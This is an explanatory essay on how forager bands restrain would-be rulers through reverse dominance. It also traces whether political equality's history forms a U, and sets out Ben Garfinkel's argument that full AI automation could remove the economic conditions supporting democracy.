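# Forager equality, reverse dominance and whether democracy can survive AI

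## How do foragers keep anyone from ruling them?

Political equality means that no one in a group can command the other adults. It is distinct from equality of wealth and equality between the sexes. For most of the past five thousand years, large societies have been ruled by an elite, the small group that holds most political power or wealth. Modern democracies, whose leaders must win broadly fair elections in which a large share of the people can vote, come closer to political equality. So do many bands of foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering. If political equality depends on particular conditions, artificial intelligence (AI) that did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people might remove them. Foragers are a good place to start looking for those conditions because they stay equal without constitutions, courts or elections.

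In his influential account, *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that foragers gang up on anyone who tries to rule them.

### Boehm's theory

The African great apes live in groups with marked ranks, and so do people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states. Nomadic foragers, who move camp often and store little food, do not. In 1991 the anthropologist Bruce Knauft described this pattern as a U, with foragers at the bottom. Boehm thinks humans never lost the apes' desire for rank. In his view, people inherit conflicting tendencies to dominate when they can, submit when they must, and resent submitting. A hierarchy forms when weaker people each face a bully alone, because giving way is usually safest, but if they act together they can overpower any single bully.

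A rough calculation shows why even ambitious people might join in. Boehm estimates that a nomadic band has only half a dozen or so adult hunters. Suppose that one of six hunters will rule and each is equally likely to be that man. Each then has a one-in-six chance of giving orders and a five-in-six chance of taking them. He is better off giving up the chance to rule in order to avoid being ruled, unless ruling would benefit him more than five times as much as being ruled would harm him. The strongest man has better odds than one in six, which is why the others watch him.

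Boehm calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which a group's ordinary members jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. On this view, foragers do have a hierarchy, with these ordinary members at the top.

Such a coalition has to agree on what counts as an offence. Foragers do, because they share what anthropologists call an egalitarian ethos, a set of values by which they condemn boasting, stinginess and, above all, giving orders to one's peers. Bands do have leaders, but they hold them to these values most strictly. A leader may only advise, and people expect him to be generous and even-tempered. Among the Assiniboin of North America, the chief tended to be the poorest man in camp. The !Kung of the Kalahari desert told the anthropologist Richard Lee that they had headmen, since "each of us is headman over himself".

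The theory starts from an innate drive to dominate, which Robert Kelly rejected in a 1995 book on forager societies. He traced inequality instead to individuals trying to maximise their reproductive success. Boehm replied that animals which compete face to face do so by threatening and giving way, so natural selection will have kept both dispositions. Boehm (2000), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, added that humans, chimpanzees and bonobos all vie for status and all form coalitions, so their common ancestor probably did too. The evidence that the drive is innate remains indirect. But the rest of the theory needs only that someone in a band will eventually try to get above the others, and field reports from several continents describe people doing that.

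### From ridicule to killing

A levelling sanction is a penalty, from ridicule to killing, that a group uses against a member who tries to dominate. Foragers use mild sanctions early, often before anyone has done wrong. A !Kung hunter who has brought down a large animal sits quietly until somebody asks, then says he saw next to nothing. The people who fetch the meat complain that it was hardly worth the walk. A healer told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat begins to see himself as a chief and the rest as his servants, so the others belittle his catch, and "in this way we cool his heart and make him gentle". The owner of the first arrow to strike the animal gets the credit and must share out the meat. Because the !Kung trade arrows often, this role does not always fall to the best hunters, even when they made the kill.

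Plain criticism is part of daily talk. In 1974 and 1996–97, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner took notes on 308 conversations among the !Kung, also known as the Ju/'hoansi. According to a summary by the website Peaceful Societies, 193 contained praise or criticism of someone's behaviour, and 171 of those were critical. The count shows that the !Kung judge each other freely, but people criticise one another for much besides bossiness, so it doesn't measure how often they put down a would-be ruler.

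Where criticism is not enough, people have other means. Boehm gives these examples among many:

- **Ridicule.** When a Hadza man in Tanzania set himself up as a chief and tried to get others to work for him, they let him see that they found it funny.
- **Disobedience.** The Arapaho of North America let a chief whom they no longer respected keep his title, and ignored his orders.
- **Temporary expulsion.** The Aranda of Australia sent an older man away for several weeks after he tried to usurp other people's ritual rights.
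- **Desertion.** The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent. This spares a band the confrontation that throwing a dangerous man out would require.

Foragers resort to killing when nobody dares to criticise a person, typically a man who has killed more than once or a shaman whose magic people fear. Whoever attacks him may die in the attempt, and the target's relatives may take revenge. To reduce the risk of revenge, bands agree on the killing together and often give the task to one of the man's own kin. The Iliaura of Australia instead handed over a quarrelsome man, "strong in magic", to an Aranda party seeking vengeance. When some !Kung attacked a repeat killer in broad daylight, on the spur of the moment, there were other casualties. Boehm accepts that foragers have high homicide rates per head and that many killings are between men over women.

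### An offence and its outcome

Ethnographers have seldom watched a sanction from beginning to end. The fullest account in Boehm's book is about an anthropologist, Jean Briggs. In the 1960s she lived with the Utku, a band of fewer than three dozen Inuit in Arctic Canada, as the adopted daughter of a man called Inuttiaq. The Utku fear anger because they think an angry person may one day kill. Briggs wept and scolded, and once, when slush fell into her typewriter, she threw a knife into a pile of fish. The Utku put up with this for more than a year.

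Then some sportsmen flew in to fish, borrowed the band's two canoes and ruined one. The Utku resented such requests but never refused them. When the visitors asked for the remaining canoe, Briggs told them heatedly that the band depended on it. Their guide said the visitors would do without it if the owner objected. Inuttiaq, put on the spot, said they could have it, and Briggs strode off to cry in her tent.

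Nobody reproached her and people stayed polite, but they visited her less, left sooner and discouraged her from visiting them. She learned from a letter she happened to see that the band wanted her gone. The Utku warmed to her whenever she kept her temper for a while, but drew back again when loneliness made her break down. After about three months, a third party explained to them that she had been angry on their behalf, and they gradually accepted her again.

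Briggs attributed the episode to the Utku horror of anger. Boehm adds a political reading, that the band was also reacting to her presuming to speak for all of them. Her outbursts had gone on for months, but the ostracism began in earnest only after she did this. Inuttiaq later told her he thought she was a leader in her own country, which fits Boehm's reading but does not settle the matter, because she had been angry and presumptuous at the same moment.

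As the band's lay religious leader, Inuttiaq had started telling people when to stand during services. They obeyed at first, but then fewer and fewer did, and he gave up. At home, however, he could order his wife and younger kinsmen about, and the rest of the band did not consider it their business.

The equality that Boehm describes holds mainly among adult men, or among heads of households. Men bring in the big game that the whole band shares, and they commit nearly all the homicides, so they have the prestige and the means to dominate. When a visiting scientist refused to believe that the Ona of Tierra del Fuego had no chiefs, an Ona man named Kankoat politely told him that they had many: "The men are all captains and all the women are sailors." How far husbands rule their wives varies a good deal between societies, and some !Kung leaders are women. Still, in many bands, adults are free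 from one another's commands only outside the family.

### How good the evidence is

Boehm started collecting such cases in 1981 and published the main results in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993), an article of his printed with comments by other scholars. He searched the literature on hundreds of small societies, including herders and farmers. By 1999 he estimated that he had covered perhaps half of the ethnography available in English or French, favouring the better books. In scores of books on foragers, he found only a few dozen usable reports of sanctions, with killings on three continents and desertions on two.

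He used any source with useful material on how followers restrain leaders, and he acknowledges that this is not a proper sample. His choice is understandable, because most ethnographies don't cover the subject and a random sample would have yielded very little. The cases show that foragers on different continents restrain upstarts in similar ways, and that some of these foragers can explain why. But they cannot show how often upstarts appear, how often sanctions succeed, or whether bands that punish more are more equal. They also cannot show that prehistoric bands behaved the same way, an inference that *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) questions.

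Boehm also looked for cases in which a band failed to stop a man from dominating it. He found one, a physically powerful shaman in Greenland who had killed repeatedly and was still unpunished when the observers left. He knows of no nomadic band in which such a man ruled for life or passed his power to a successor. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because an anthropologist who stays for a year or two will usually miss a rare crisis, whether the band or the would-be ruler wins.

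Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, studied punishment more systematically, using 131 mostly non-industrial societies that they did not choose for their politics. They searched ethnographic documents for punishments of five offences: adultery, rape, religious violations, violations of food norms and cowardice in war. They found physical punishment in 38 per cent of the documents, material penalties such as fines in 35 per cent, execution in 34 per cent and damage to reputation in 25 per cent. Reputational punishment was associated with egalitarian societies and with societies that do not store food, the opposite of what they had predicted. In their model, the probability that the association runs in that direction was 96 per cent for egalitarianism and 91 per cent for the absence of food storage.

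That fits the !Kung well. The result for killing fits less well, because evidence of execution was moderately associated with stratified societies. The comparison tests Boehm's argument only indirectly, because the five offences did not include trying to dominate others. Longer documents also recorded more punishments of every kind, so many of the apparent absences are probably gaps in reporting.

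Other anthropologists have doubted that small societies punish as communities at all, and have put more weight on victims who retaliate for themselves. *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, a larger coding effort by Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, counts against them. It coded 3,961 passages about 60 societies and estimated that people other than the victim punished offenders in 94 per cent of the societies, while victims retaliated in 67 per cent. Third parties punished offenders among hunter-gatherers too, without courts or police. (The search headings included police and the execution of justice, which will have favoured communal punishment somewhat.) But punishment on behalf of the community was, if anything, more common in societies with specialised roles and political integration. Collective punishment therefore does not make a society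 equal, and Boehm's bands differ from other societies in whom they punish.

### What the arrangement depends on

Foragers can collectively punish their most powerful members, which a king's subjects usually cannot do, partly because forager bands are small. A band often has 30 to 50 people, who know one another's conduct in detail. Language also helps. Boehm thinks that full moral communities became possible only with language, which let people define an offence and keep track of offenders. Gossip lets the members of a band share their opinions of a man behind his back, so they know that the others agree before anyone confronts him.

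Weapons also help keep anyone from ruling. Hadza men carry arms that can kill large game, so any of them can kill the strongest man in camp from ambush or in his sleep. In *Zoon politikon*, Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2015) write that our ancestors benefited from hunting and scavenging together once they came to depend on the meat of large animals. They argue that the spears and stone points used for hunting then undermined the dominance hierarchy usual among primates. In a later version of the paper (2019), they write that this change favored individuals who could communicate and persuade.

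The Hadza example doesn't quite fit the idea of a coalition, because a man who can kill a sleeping bully needs no allies. Some of the equality that Boehm credits to the group may come from each man being dangerous on his own. Either way, a would-be ruler in a band has no bodyguards or loyal police force, so the community can easily kill him, as Boehm and colleagues point out. The same weapons would presumably undermine equality if only a ruler's followers carried them.

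People can also leave. Families have relatives, in-laws or trading partners in other bands. A leader who oversteps can't make them stay, because no leader privately controls the local food. Leaving is riskier in some places than in others. In the Arctic, living alone meant almost certain death, so exile was a terrible threat, but it was also harder to walk away from a bully.

The last condition is that there is little to hoard. James Woodburn, who worked with the Hadza, linked equality to what he called immediate-return foraging, in which people store hardly any food and share large game widely. An ambitious man then has no stockpile he can use to buy supporters.

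Some scholars have thought this kind of condition enough by itself. Morton Fried argued in 1967 that nomadic life makes people equal whether or not they care about equality, because small cooperative groups on the move cannot accumulate wealth. Others added scattered food supplies or changing band membership as causes. Boehm and colleagues answer that political equality also occurs among settled gardeners and herders, where many of these causes are missing. Such groups share a small size and a belief in equality.

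The reply refutes any claim that a single feature of the environment explains equality everywhere. It is a weaker objection to a combined view, in which equality depends both on deliberate sanctions and on ecology, which determines how much an upstart can gain and how easily the others can stop him. Boehm's own exceptions support the combined view, since the foragers he names as hierarchical, such as the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest and the Calusa of Florida, were relatively settled. But settling down does not immediately end people's ability to check their leaders. The Yokuts of California were largely settled and had chiefs who more or less inherited the position, yet when a chief made unfair decisions, people left him in office and turned to another chief.

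## Does the history of political equality form a U?

Writers on this subject use two U-shaped curves, which are easy to confuse because foragers are at the bottom of one and near the top of the other.

Knauft's curve tracks hierarchy from humanity's ape-like ancestors through foragers to chiefdoms and states. In Boehm's theory, hierarchy rose again at the end because people in larger societies still wanted rank but could no longer keep one another in check.

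The equality curve tracks political equality and leaves out the apes. It is high among foragers, low under agrarian states and higher again in modern democracies. Boehm describes a similar history, in which humans were basically egalitarian until about twelve thousand years ago and the trend has run towards hierarchy for more than five thousand years. In the past few centuries, he writes, people in America and Europe, and later in India and Latin America, have reversed it "as much as is feasible in large nations".

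Peter Turchin, who studies long-run history with mathematical models, combines the two curves into one in a post that the blog Isegoria quotes at length. In his account, hierarchy fell from apes to foragers, rose with the first states and then fell again, so the line has three strokes, like a Z.

| | Ape-like ancestors | Nomadic foragers | Agrarian states | Modern democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
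| Knauft's curve (hierarchy) | high | low | high | not covered |
| Equality curve (political equality) | not covered | high | low | higher again |
| Turchin's Z (hierarchy) | high | low | high | lower |

Turchin puts the last turn much earlier than Boehm does. The rulers of the earliest states usually claimed to be gods as well as kings and had power of life and death over their subjects, and many of these states practised human sacrifice on a large scale. In Turchin's account, the religions and philosophies of about 800 to 200 BCE began to impose limits on such rulers. That was a real change, but even when kings stopped claiming to be gods, their subjects still couldn't dismiss them, so Boehm's date is the better one for political equality.

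### Were prehistoric foragers equal?

Researchers infer the high starting point of the equality curve from foragers whom outsiders have described in the past few centuries, because nobody can observe prehistoric bands restraining bullies. According to *The Evolution of Equality*, scholars from the 1950s onwards listed the egalitarian habits of modern hunter-gatherers and projected them onto our earliest ancestors.

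Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that recent foragers are a poor guide to the distant past. Farmers had taken many of the richest places, such as the Nile valley, long before anthropologists arrived. Outside rule also changed how foragers governed themselves. An observer reported in 1928 that !Kung leaders inherited their position and had considerable influence. By the 1950s, after Tswana headmen had taken control of !Kung territory with the state's backing, the anthropologist Lorna Marshall found that !Kung leaders could not coerce anyone. The 1928 report doesn't contradict Boehm, because leaders can have considerable influence without the power to command. But some of the equality that Lee later saw among the !Kung may have been recent.

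Settled foragers are a bigger problem for the curve. Singh and Glowacki list 34 regions where foragers lived in one place for all or much of the year. The Calusa of Florida, who lived mainly on fish and other aquatic food, had a hereditary ruler, full-time soldiers and 50 to 60 villages under one government. Societies like this tend to arise where food is dense, rich and predictable. A family that holds a good fishing ground can demand service from others, who will accept it as long as leaving would be worse.

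The list is less damaging than its length suggests. Singh and Glowacki mark inequality in only 17 of the 34 cases, and they count large differences in wealth as inequality, as well as differences in rank and coercive power. Only two of the 17, the Natufians of the Middle East and the mammoth hunters of the Russian Plain, go back to before the last Ice Age ended 11,700 years ago. A few Ice Age graves in Europe also suggest inequality. Some hold children buried with lavish goods, such as carved mammoth ivory, that they can hardly have earned, but archaeologists still disagree about what these burials mean.

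For earlier periods, Singh and Glowacki rely on 27 African sites, dated to between about 130,000 and 40,000 years ago, where people exploited shellfish, fish or other reliable food. Archaeologists can tell what these people ate, but not whether anyone gave them orders. Singh and Glowacki argue that because such food went with rank among later foragers, it probably did then too. They acknowledge that the African record lacks conclusive finds, and point out that the sea has probably covered many of the most promising sites.

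They also point out that ranked societies could have occupied little land and still have been home to many people. If 499 of 500 equal patches of land had as few people as !Kung country (10 to 16 per 100 square kilometres) and one was as crowded as the densest forager settlements of New Guinea (2,500), that one patch would hold between a quarter and a third of the total population.

Boehm's best defence is that he was writing about nomads. He says the weak kept the strong down "as long as hunting bands remained mobile", so chiefs among settled fishing peoples don't contradict him. Archaeologists also rarely find institutionalised inequality before about 11,000 years ago, according to *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* (2023), although some dispute this and short episodes may have left no trace. But this defence doesn't support Boehm's broader claim that humans in general were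 egalitarian before farming, unless nearly all of them were nomadic. Boehm later built a database of 150 forager societies that he considered comparable to those of the late Ice Age. By leaving out settled societies, he assumed that nearly all foragers of that period were nomadic, which Singh and Glowacki dispute.

Some societies may have had no fixed place on the curve. In *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'* (2015), the archaeologist David Wengrow and the anthropologist David Graeber propose that Ice Age foragers deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality as the seasons changed. In more recent parallels, some Arctic peoples spent the summer in small mobile camps and the winter in large villages, and on the North American Plains, military societies enforced order during the buffalo hunt. Unlike a king's subjects, people who took orders during the hunt could expect them to stop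 when it ended. If the proposal is right, equality was one of several arrangements that people knew how to make.

Researchers also dispute what "egalitarian" means. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, show that societies called egalitarian are often unequal in seven respects, including leadership, gender, material goods and number of children. They propose to call a society egalitarian if most of its members can secure their own resources, status and autonomy. People in such societies may simply refuse to be pushed around, whether or not they value fairness. Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, found common patterns in how four independent African hunter-gatherer groups stay egalitarian. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden's definition suits Boehm's theory that people keep defending their equality, and a gap in wealth or skill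 does not by itself refute the theory. The definition also means that evidence about wealth can't settle how much political equality past societies had.

### How farming helped rulers

Farming could undo most of the conditions that keep a band equal. Grain ripens at a known time and keeps for years, so a ruler's men can find it, take a share and store it to feed supporters. A farmer who has cleared and watered a field loses that work by leaving, and may have nowhere to go if desert or other people's fields surround the valley. Farming also feeds more people on the same land. Turchin argues that a group can run its affairs face to face only up to about 100 to 200 people. A chain of command has no such limit, because each person deals with only one superior and a few subordinates. If every leader has ten subordinates, there are a thousand people three levels down and a million six levels down.

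In Turchin's view, war made these larger groups hard to resist, because big armies under central command beat small ones. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used a databank of past societies to test 17 possible causes of societies growing large and complex. Their best-supported model combined rising agricultural productivity with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry. This model does not necessarily explain autocracy, because a large society need not have an autocrat.

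If farming by itself had produced rulers, they should have appeared soon after it. In *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, Bowles and Fochesato (2024) found that lasting inequality of wealth arrived at least four thousand years after farming began. They assembled 185 estimates of inequality, nearly all from western Eurasia between the end of the Ice Age and the Roman Empire, based on the sizes of houses and stores, landholdings and grave goods. Each estimate is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all households own the same and 1 when one household owns everything. The average is about 0.7 in later states without large-scale slavery. Before about 3300 BCE, only a few places came near that level, among them Ur and Tell Brak in Mesopotamia.

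Bowles and Fochesato's explanation starts with the ox-drawn plough. When people farmed with hoes, land was plentiful and a household's output depended on how many workers it had. A household with oxen could farm far more land, so land became scarce and worth inheriting. In their model, inequality settles at s²/(1 − β²), where s² measures how much luck sets households apart in each generation and β is roughly the share of their parents' advantage that children keep. Among small-scale farmers studied by anthropologists, β for material wealth averages 0.48, and at that value inheritance raises inequality only about 30 per cent above what luck alone would produce. If β were 0.8, inheritance would nearly triple it. They think the plough raised both s² and β. The new fortunes might still have faded, as earlier ones had, if elites in the first states had not gained the power to protect them. Slavery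 then let the rich own and bequeath labour as well.

Until then, they suggest, many farmers were as hard on ambitious people as foragers are. The archaeologist Ian Hodder calls some of these early communities "aggressively egalitarian". Bowles and Fochesato regard much of their account as plausible conjecture. That seems right, because archaeologists can't tell from the size of a house whether ridicule stopped someone from building a bigger one.

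People who lived in similar houses may also have had unequal power. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (2025) compares early farmers with New Guinea gardeners who left their plots fallow for more than ten or twelve years. Wealth differed little among these gardeners. Some of their communities had no leaders, but in others men struggled for dominance and won it through hunting, ritual and especially war. The four-thousand-year delay therefore shows that farming did not quickly make some families rich, but political equality could have declined before wealth became unequal.

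### States whose rulers needed consent

The low stretch of the equality curve is uneven as well. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage describes what he calls early democracy, in which rulers had to seek the consent of councils or assemblies. He finds it on several continents, not just in Athens. He argues that rulers shared power when they didn't know how much people produced, when people could move away, and when there was no bureaucracy to collect taxes without the people's help. Ali Ahmed and Stasavage tested the first idea on a worldwide sample of premodern societies. Councils were more common where the quality of farmland varied a lot from place to place, which would have made it harder for a ruler to guess what each farmer could pay.

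Archaeologists have since looked for shared government in places that left few or no written records. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) scored 40 cases from 31 polities on an index of autocracy, using signs such as the size of the palace, the space for public gatherings, and whether public art glorified a ruler. Athens and republican Rome scored as relatively democratic, as did the Iroquois in North America, Teotihuacan and Monte Albán in Mexico, and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley. Monte Albán kept its collective government for more than a thousand years.

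Large populations were only slightly more likely to have autocrats. Population size accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in autocracy. The time since farming began in the region accounted for 5 per cent, a link too weak to distinguish from chance. The source of a government's income accounted for 54 per cent. Governments that relied more on income from mines, trade routes, war booty or slave estates were much more autocratic.

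In the Scientific American interview *What archaeology reveals about the rise of all-powerful rulers*, Feinman explains the link by comparing two Mesoamerican societies. Classic Maya kings controlled valuable trade along the Usumacinta River, and their temples had room for two or three people at the top. Teotihuacan probably relied on labour and taxes from its own residents. Its pyramids had room for ten or twelve people at the top, and archaeologists who tunnelled under the three largest found no king's grave. A ruler with a silver mine only has to pay the guards, but a government that needs a little from many people, some of whom could leave, has to keep them willing to contribute.

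A plaza is ambiguous evidence of shared power, because it can hold an assembly or a royal parade. The experts who scored each government's autocracy also scored its finances, and many expected the two to go together, which may have influenced their scores. They chose cases they knew well, so the results show that large agrarian societies could share power but not how often they did. The sample also has no nomadic bands, since each case centres on the capital or main settlement of a polity. The weak effect of farming therefore comes from comparing polities, and provides little evidence of how far equality fell when people stopped living in bands.

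Graeber and Wengrow go further in *How to change the course of human history* (2018), writing that the first cities were "often robustly egalitarian". Evidence from Teotihuacan partly supports this. But a council can restrain a king while its members rule everyone else, and Athenian citizens governed themselves while owning slaves and excluding women. Early democracy raises the bottom of the U in some places, often only for part of the population.

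War's effect on inequality also depended on institutions. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* (2025) reports that, worldwide, societies with less collective government had more unequal houses at fortified sites than at unfortified ones. In Southwest Asia, the Gini coefficient for these societies was 0.41 at fortified sites and 0.30 at unfortified ones. An outside threat may help a ruler most where his power is already unchecked.

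### A vote and a veto

Modern democracy gives people a different kind of power from the one foragers have. A forager who dislikes a leader's plan can ignore it or move to another band. If a camp has six hunters and one leaves, it loses a sixth of its hunters, so the others have good reason to listen to him. He has something close to a veto, at least over what he himself must do. A voter among millions has nothing like it, and the winners of an election can tax and conscript the people who voted against them, and send the police if they refuse. No modern state has political equality if that means that no one can command other adults.

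Citizens do have the collective power to dismiss the people who command them. Foragers have a similar joint hold over a leader, but citizens can use theirs only at intervals, and only if officials count the votes honestly and the losers leave office. Stasavage draws a similar contrast between modern democracy and early democracy, in which fewer people took part, but did so often and could withhold consent from a particular measure. Boehm regards modern democracy as a sensible compromise, in which people give up some freedom for order and stay suspicious of whoever governs. He thinks their ultimate protection is the possibility that they will rebel.

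In breadth, modern democracy does better than many bands. Women vote on the same terms as men, whereas forager equality often leaves wives out.

So the curve holds up best as two comparisons. Recent nomadic foragers were much freer of their leaders than most subjects of kings and emperors, and citizens of modern democracies have more control over their rulers than those subjects had. How equal prehistoric foragers were overall is unknown. Equality declined greatly under agrarian states in many places, but the decline did not follow automatically from farming or from the size of a society. The modern rise does not restore the forager's veto, and it is very recent, since almost no country let women vote in national elections before the twentieth century.

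## Why does Garfinkel expect democracy to recede, and where do foragers come in?

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, bets in his blog essay *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) that the modern rise of democracy will not last. He uses "proper democracy" to mean roughly what Stasavage calls modern democracy. He warns in a footnote that he hasn't read that much about the subject.

Garfinkel gives two arguments for expecting democracy to recede. The first is that democracy has been rare and social trends often reverse. The second relies on an economic theory of why democracy spread. If that theory is right, full automation, in which machines do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, would remove much of what supports democracy.

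Garfinkel's essay mentions foragers in one footnote, which supports his pessimism. A reader then brought them up in a comment as a reason to doubt the forecast. The reader also cited Boehm, whom the essay never mentions.

### Five thousand years against two hundred

An outside view is a forecast based on how often similar things have happened, without a theory of the case at hand. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for nearly all of that time almost all of them were dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years, with a major reversal partway through. Some earlier small states had democratic features, but they tended to lose them as they expanded or came under the influence of larger states. Garfinkel thinks no sensible person a thousand years ago would have predicted democracy's recent surge.

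Two centuries is also a short time for a social trend. Greek democracy faded after a few centuries. Witch-hunting took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had practically vanished by the early eighteenth. Some trends last much longer. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years before they became Christian, and the rise of states shows no sign of reversing.

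One reader objected that such examples don't show what share of trends reverse, since "often" could mean 5 per cent of a very large number. The reader suggested compiling a database of historical trends to find out. Garfinkel liked the idea but warned that historians of older periods may under-record trends that soon died out, which would make trends in the database look more durable than they were.

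Without a database, a crude rule can still estimate how long democracy's rise will last. If people today are equally likely to be observing that rise at any point in its life, the chance that a trend now 200 years old will last at least another 1,000 is 200/(200 + 1,000), or one in six. The rule ignores everything about the trend except its age. Technology and the economy now change much faster than they did before the Industrial Revolution, so surviving for two centuries may be more impressive than it used to be. But the coming centuries may bring changes just as fast, and Garfinkel thinks these two considerations might cancel out.

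### If foragers count

The reader who cited Boehm pointed out that, over the very long run, autocracy is the exception. If prehistoric bands resisted would-be rulers and made decisions by consensus, people have lived under something vaguely democratic for nearly all of their existence. The reader expected others to reply that only states should count, but by the same logic someone could count only industrial states.

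A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster counts as similar. The three reference classes in this exchange give very different results. The table's figure for the age of our species, about 300,000 years, comes from Henderson's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchies*.

| Reference class | Length in years | Years in which democracy or forager equality was common | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
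| All states | 5,000 | the last 200 | 4% |
| All of human existence | 300,000 | 295,000 before states, plus the last 200 | 98% |
| Industrial states | 200 | nearly all | nearly 100% |

The 98 per cent figure is right only if people before states were politically equal, which, as another reader pointed out, Singh and Glowacki dispute. It also counts years instead of lives. The time before states was about 61 times as long as the 4,800 years in which autocratic states were the norm, but far fewer people were alive at any one time. If the average population during those 4,800 years was more than 61 times as large as before, most human life up to 1800 was lived in that period.

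Suppose, for illustration, that 2 million people were alive on average before states and 200 million afterwards. Humans would then have lived a combined 590 billion years before states and 960 billion, or 62 per cent of the total, in the age of autocracy. The true share under autocracy would be lower, because not everyone in that age lived under a state. If people lived about equally long in both periods, the same percentages apply to the number of lives. Garfinkel's forecast is about the share of people who will live under democracy, so counting lives suits it better than counting years.

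The figure for industrial states is no more reliable. Democracy has been common among them but far from universal. These states also industrialised within the same two centuries and influenced one another, so they are closer to a single case than to dozens of separate ones. An economy in which machines do all the work may also differ from an industrial one in ways that matter for democracy.

The reader concluded that base rates are a weak guide because it is hard to choose a reference class, and that forecasts should rest more on causes. That means asking why bands are egalitarian, why agrarian states were not, and why industrial economies have tended to be. This seems right, because nobody can say which past cases resemble the future without some idea of why they turned out as they did. If bands stay equal mainly because they are small, people can learn little about a nation of millions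 from 295,000 years of them.

### What democracy costs an elite

For the causes, Garfinkel turns to *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, in which the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2005) imagine a society divided into an elite and the citizens. The elite loses from democracy because the majority can tax it, so it gives way only when citizens threaten strikes, riots or, at worst, revolution. It can respond by repressing them, making concessions such as redistributing income, or handing over power.

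The elite would usually lose less by making concessions than by allowing democracy. But citizens are dangerous only for a while, for instance during a war or after a harvest fails. They know the elite can take its concessions back once the danger has passed, so they may revolt even when it offers them what they want. Democracy is a more believable promise because it gives citizens a share of power, which is harder to take back than a policy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded both men a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes this commitment problem as a reason harmful institutions persist.

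The theory also covers the survival of democracy, which matters more for Garfinkel's forecast. When an elite is briefly able to stage a coup, the majority can offer it lower taxes, but the elite has no reason to trust that taxes will stay low once it can no longer stage one. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, democracy is less stable where inequality is high and where the elite holds much of its wealth in land or other easily taxed assets.

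Garfinkel uses the theory to explain why democracy spread with industry. Landowners had a lot to fear from voters, because a government can divide an estate among the people who farm it and the owner can't move the land abroad. Dividing a car factory is messier and more likely to reduce output, and manufacturers can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Incomes also tend to be less polarised in industrial societies, so voters may demand less. Some of what they do demand, such as tax-funded schools, gives employers better workers.

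Industrialisation also made it more dangerous for rulers to refuse people political rights. People in cities could gather more easily and threaten the centres of power. Mass armies armed ordinary men, who could also resist conscription until they won political rights. Long supply chains spread the damage from unrest in one place to many others.

Full automation would reverse most of this. Nobody needs to bargain with strikers or conscripts if machines do their work, and machines might suppress protests more effectively than police can. Schools would no longer make the elite richer. People would live on welfare or investment income, and many might have only welfare. Those people would have good reason to demand radical redistribution. It would be simpler and less disruptive than before, and the rich could hardly claim to have earned their wealth by working.

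The following example is invented. Each figure is a percentage of the elite's yearly income.

| | Farming | Industry | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income lost to redistribution | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Income gained from a better-educated workforce | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Net cost of democracy** | **60** | **20** | **50** |
| Police and soldiers, or machines | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Output lost to strikes and unrest | 10 | 25 | 0 |
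| **Cost of repression** | **25** | **40** | **5** |

The landowners choose repression, which costs them 25 instead of 60. The industrialists accept democracy, which costs them 20 instead of 40. The industrialists would rather promise workers the same 30 in redistribution without giving them the vote. But suppose the workers can threaten a revolution in only one year out of ten. The industrialists would pay 30 in that year and nothing in the other nine, so their promise is worth an average of 3 a year. Workers who expect to gain more than 3 a year from a revolution will reject the promise.

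After automation, the elite goes back to repression, which now costs it 5 instead of 50. Repression would cost it less even if the cost of democracy had stayed at 20. The argument therefore depends more on machines being able to keep order at low cost than on voters demanding more.

### How far to trust the theory

Garfinkel suspects that there is a fair amount of truth in this account, but that it is incomplete. Industrialisation cannot explain why India has long been a democracy and China has not, and the theory leaves out culture.

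He also describes a rival theory by the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels, in which rich people without political power support democracy because they have more to fear from rulers who might seize their property than from voters. Industrialization helped democracy by creating many such people. Automation looks less threatening to democracy on this theory, because machine owners who didn't control the state would still want protection from those who did. But a parliament elected only by owners might be enough to protect them.

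In a related criticism, one reader said that the essay does not explain why automation would lead to dictatorship rather than rule by a fairly large elite of machine owners. The criticism is fair, but most people would lose their say in either case.

### The valley between two economies

Garfinkel compares the present to a little valley between industrialisation and widespread automation, where conditions are just right for democracy to flourish. He thinks democracy can hardly grow outside it. If he is right, the equality curve will turn down again. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) likewise argues that modern democracy arose from a unique set of conditions that may not last.

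Garfinkel writes in a footnote that hunter-gatherers were too thinly spread, and could store too little food, for states to form. When people in several parts of the world took up settled farming, states tended to follow, along with inequality, hierarchy and slavery. Garfinkel takes this as evidence that economic change can drive political change, and that it does not always make people freer.

Garfinkel calls the causal link between farming and the decline of equality very clear. That is too strong, because equality did not decline automatically wherever people farmed. But he needs only the weaker claim that a new way of making a living can remove conditions that had kept people free, and the history supports that.

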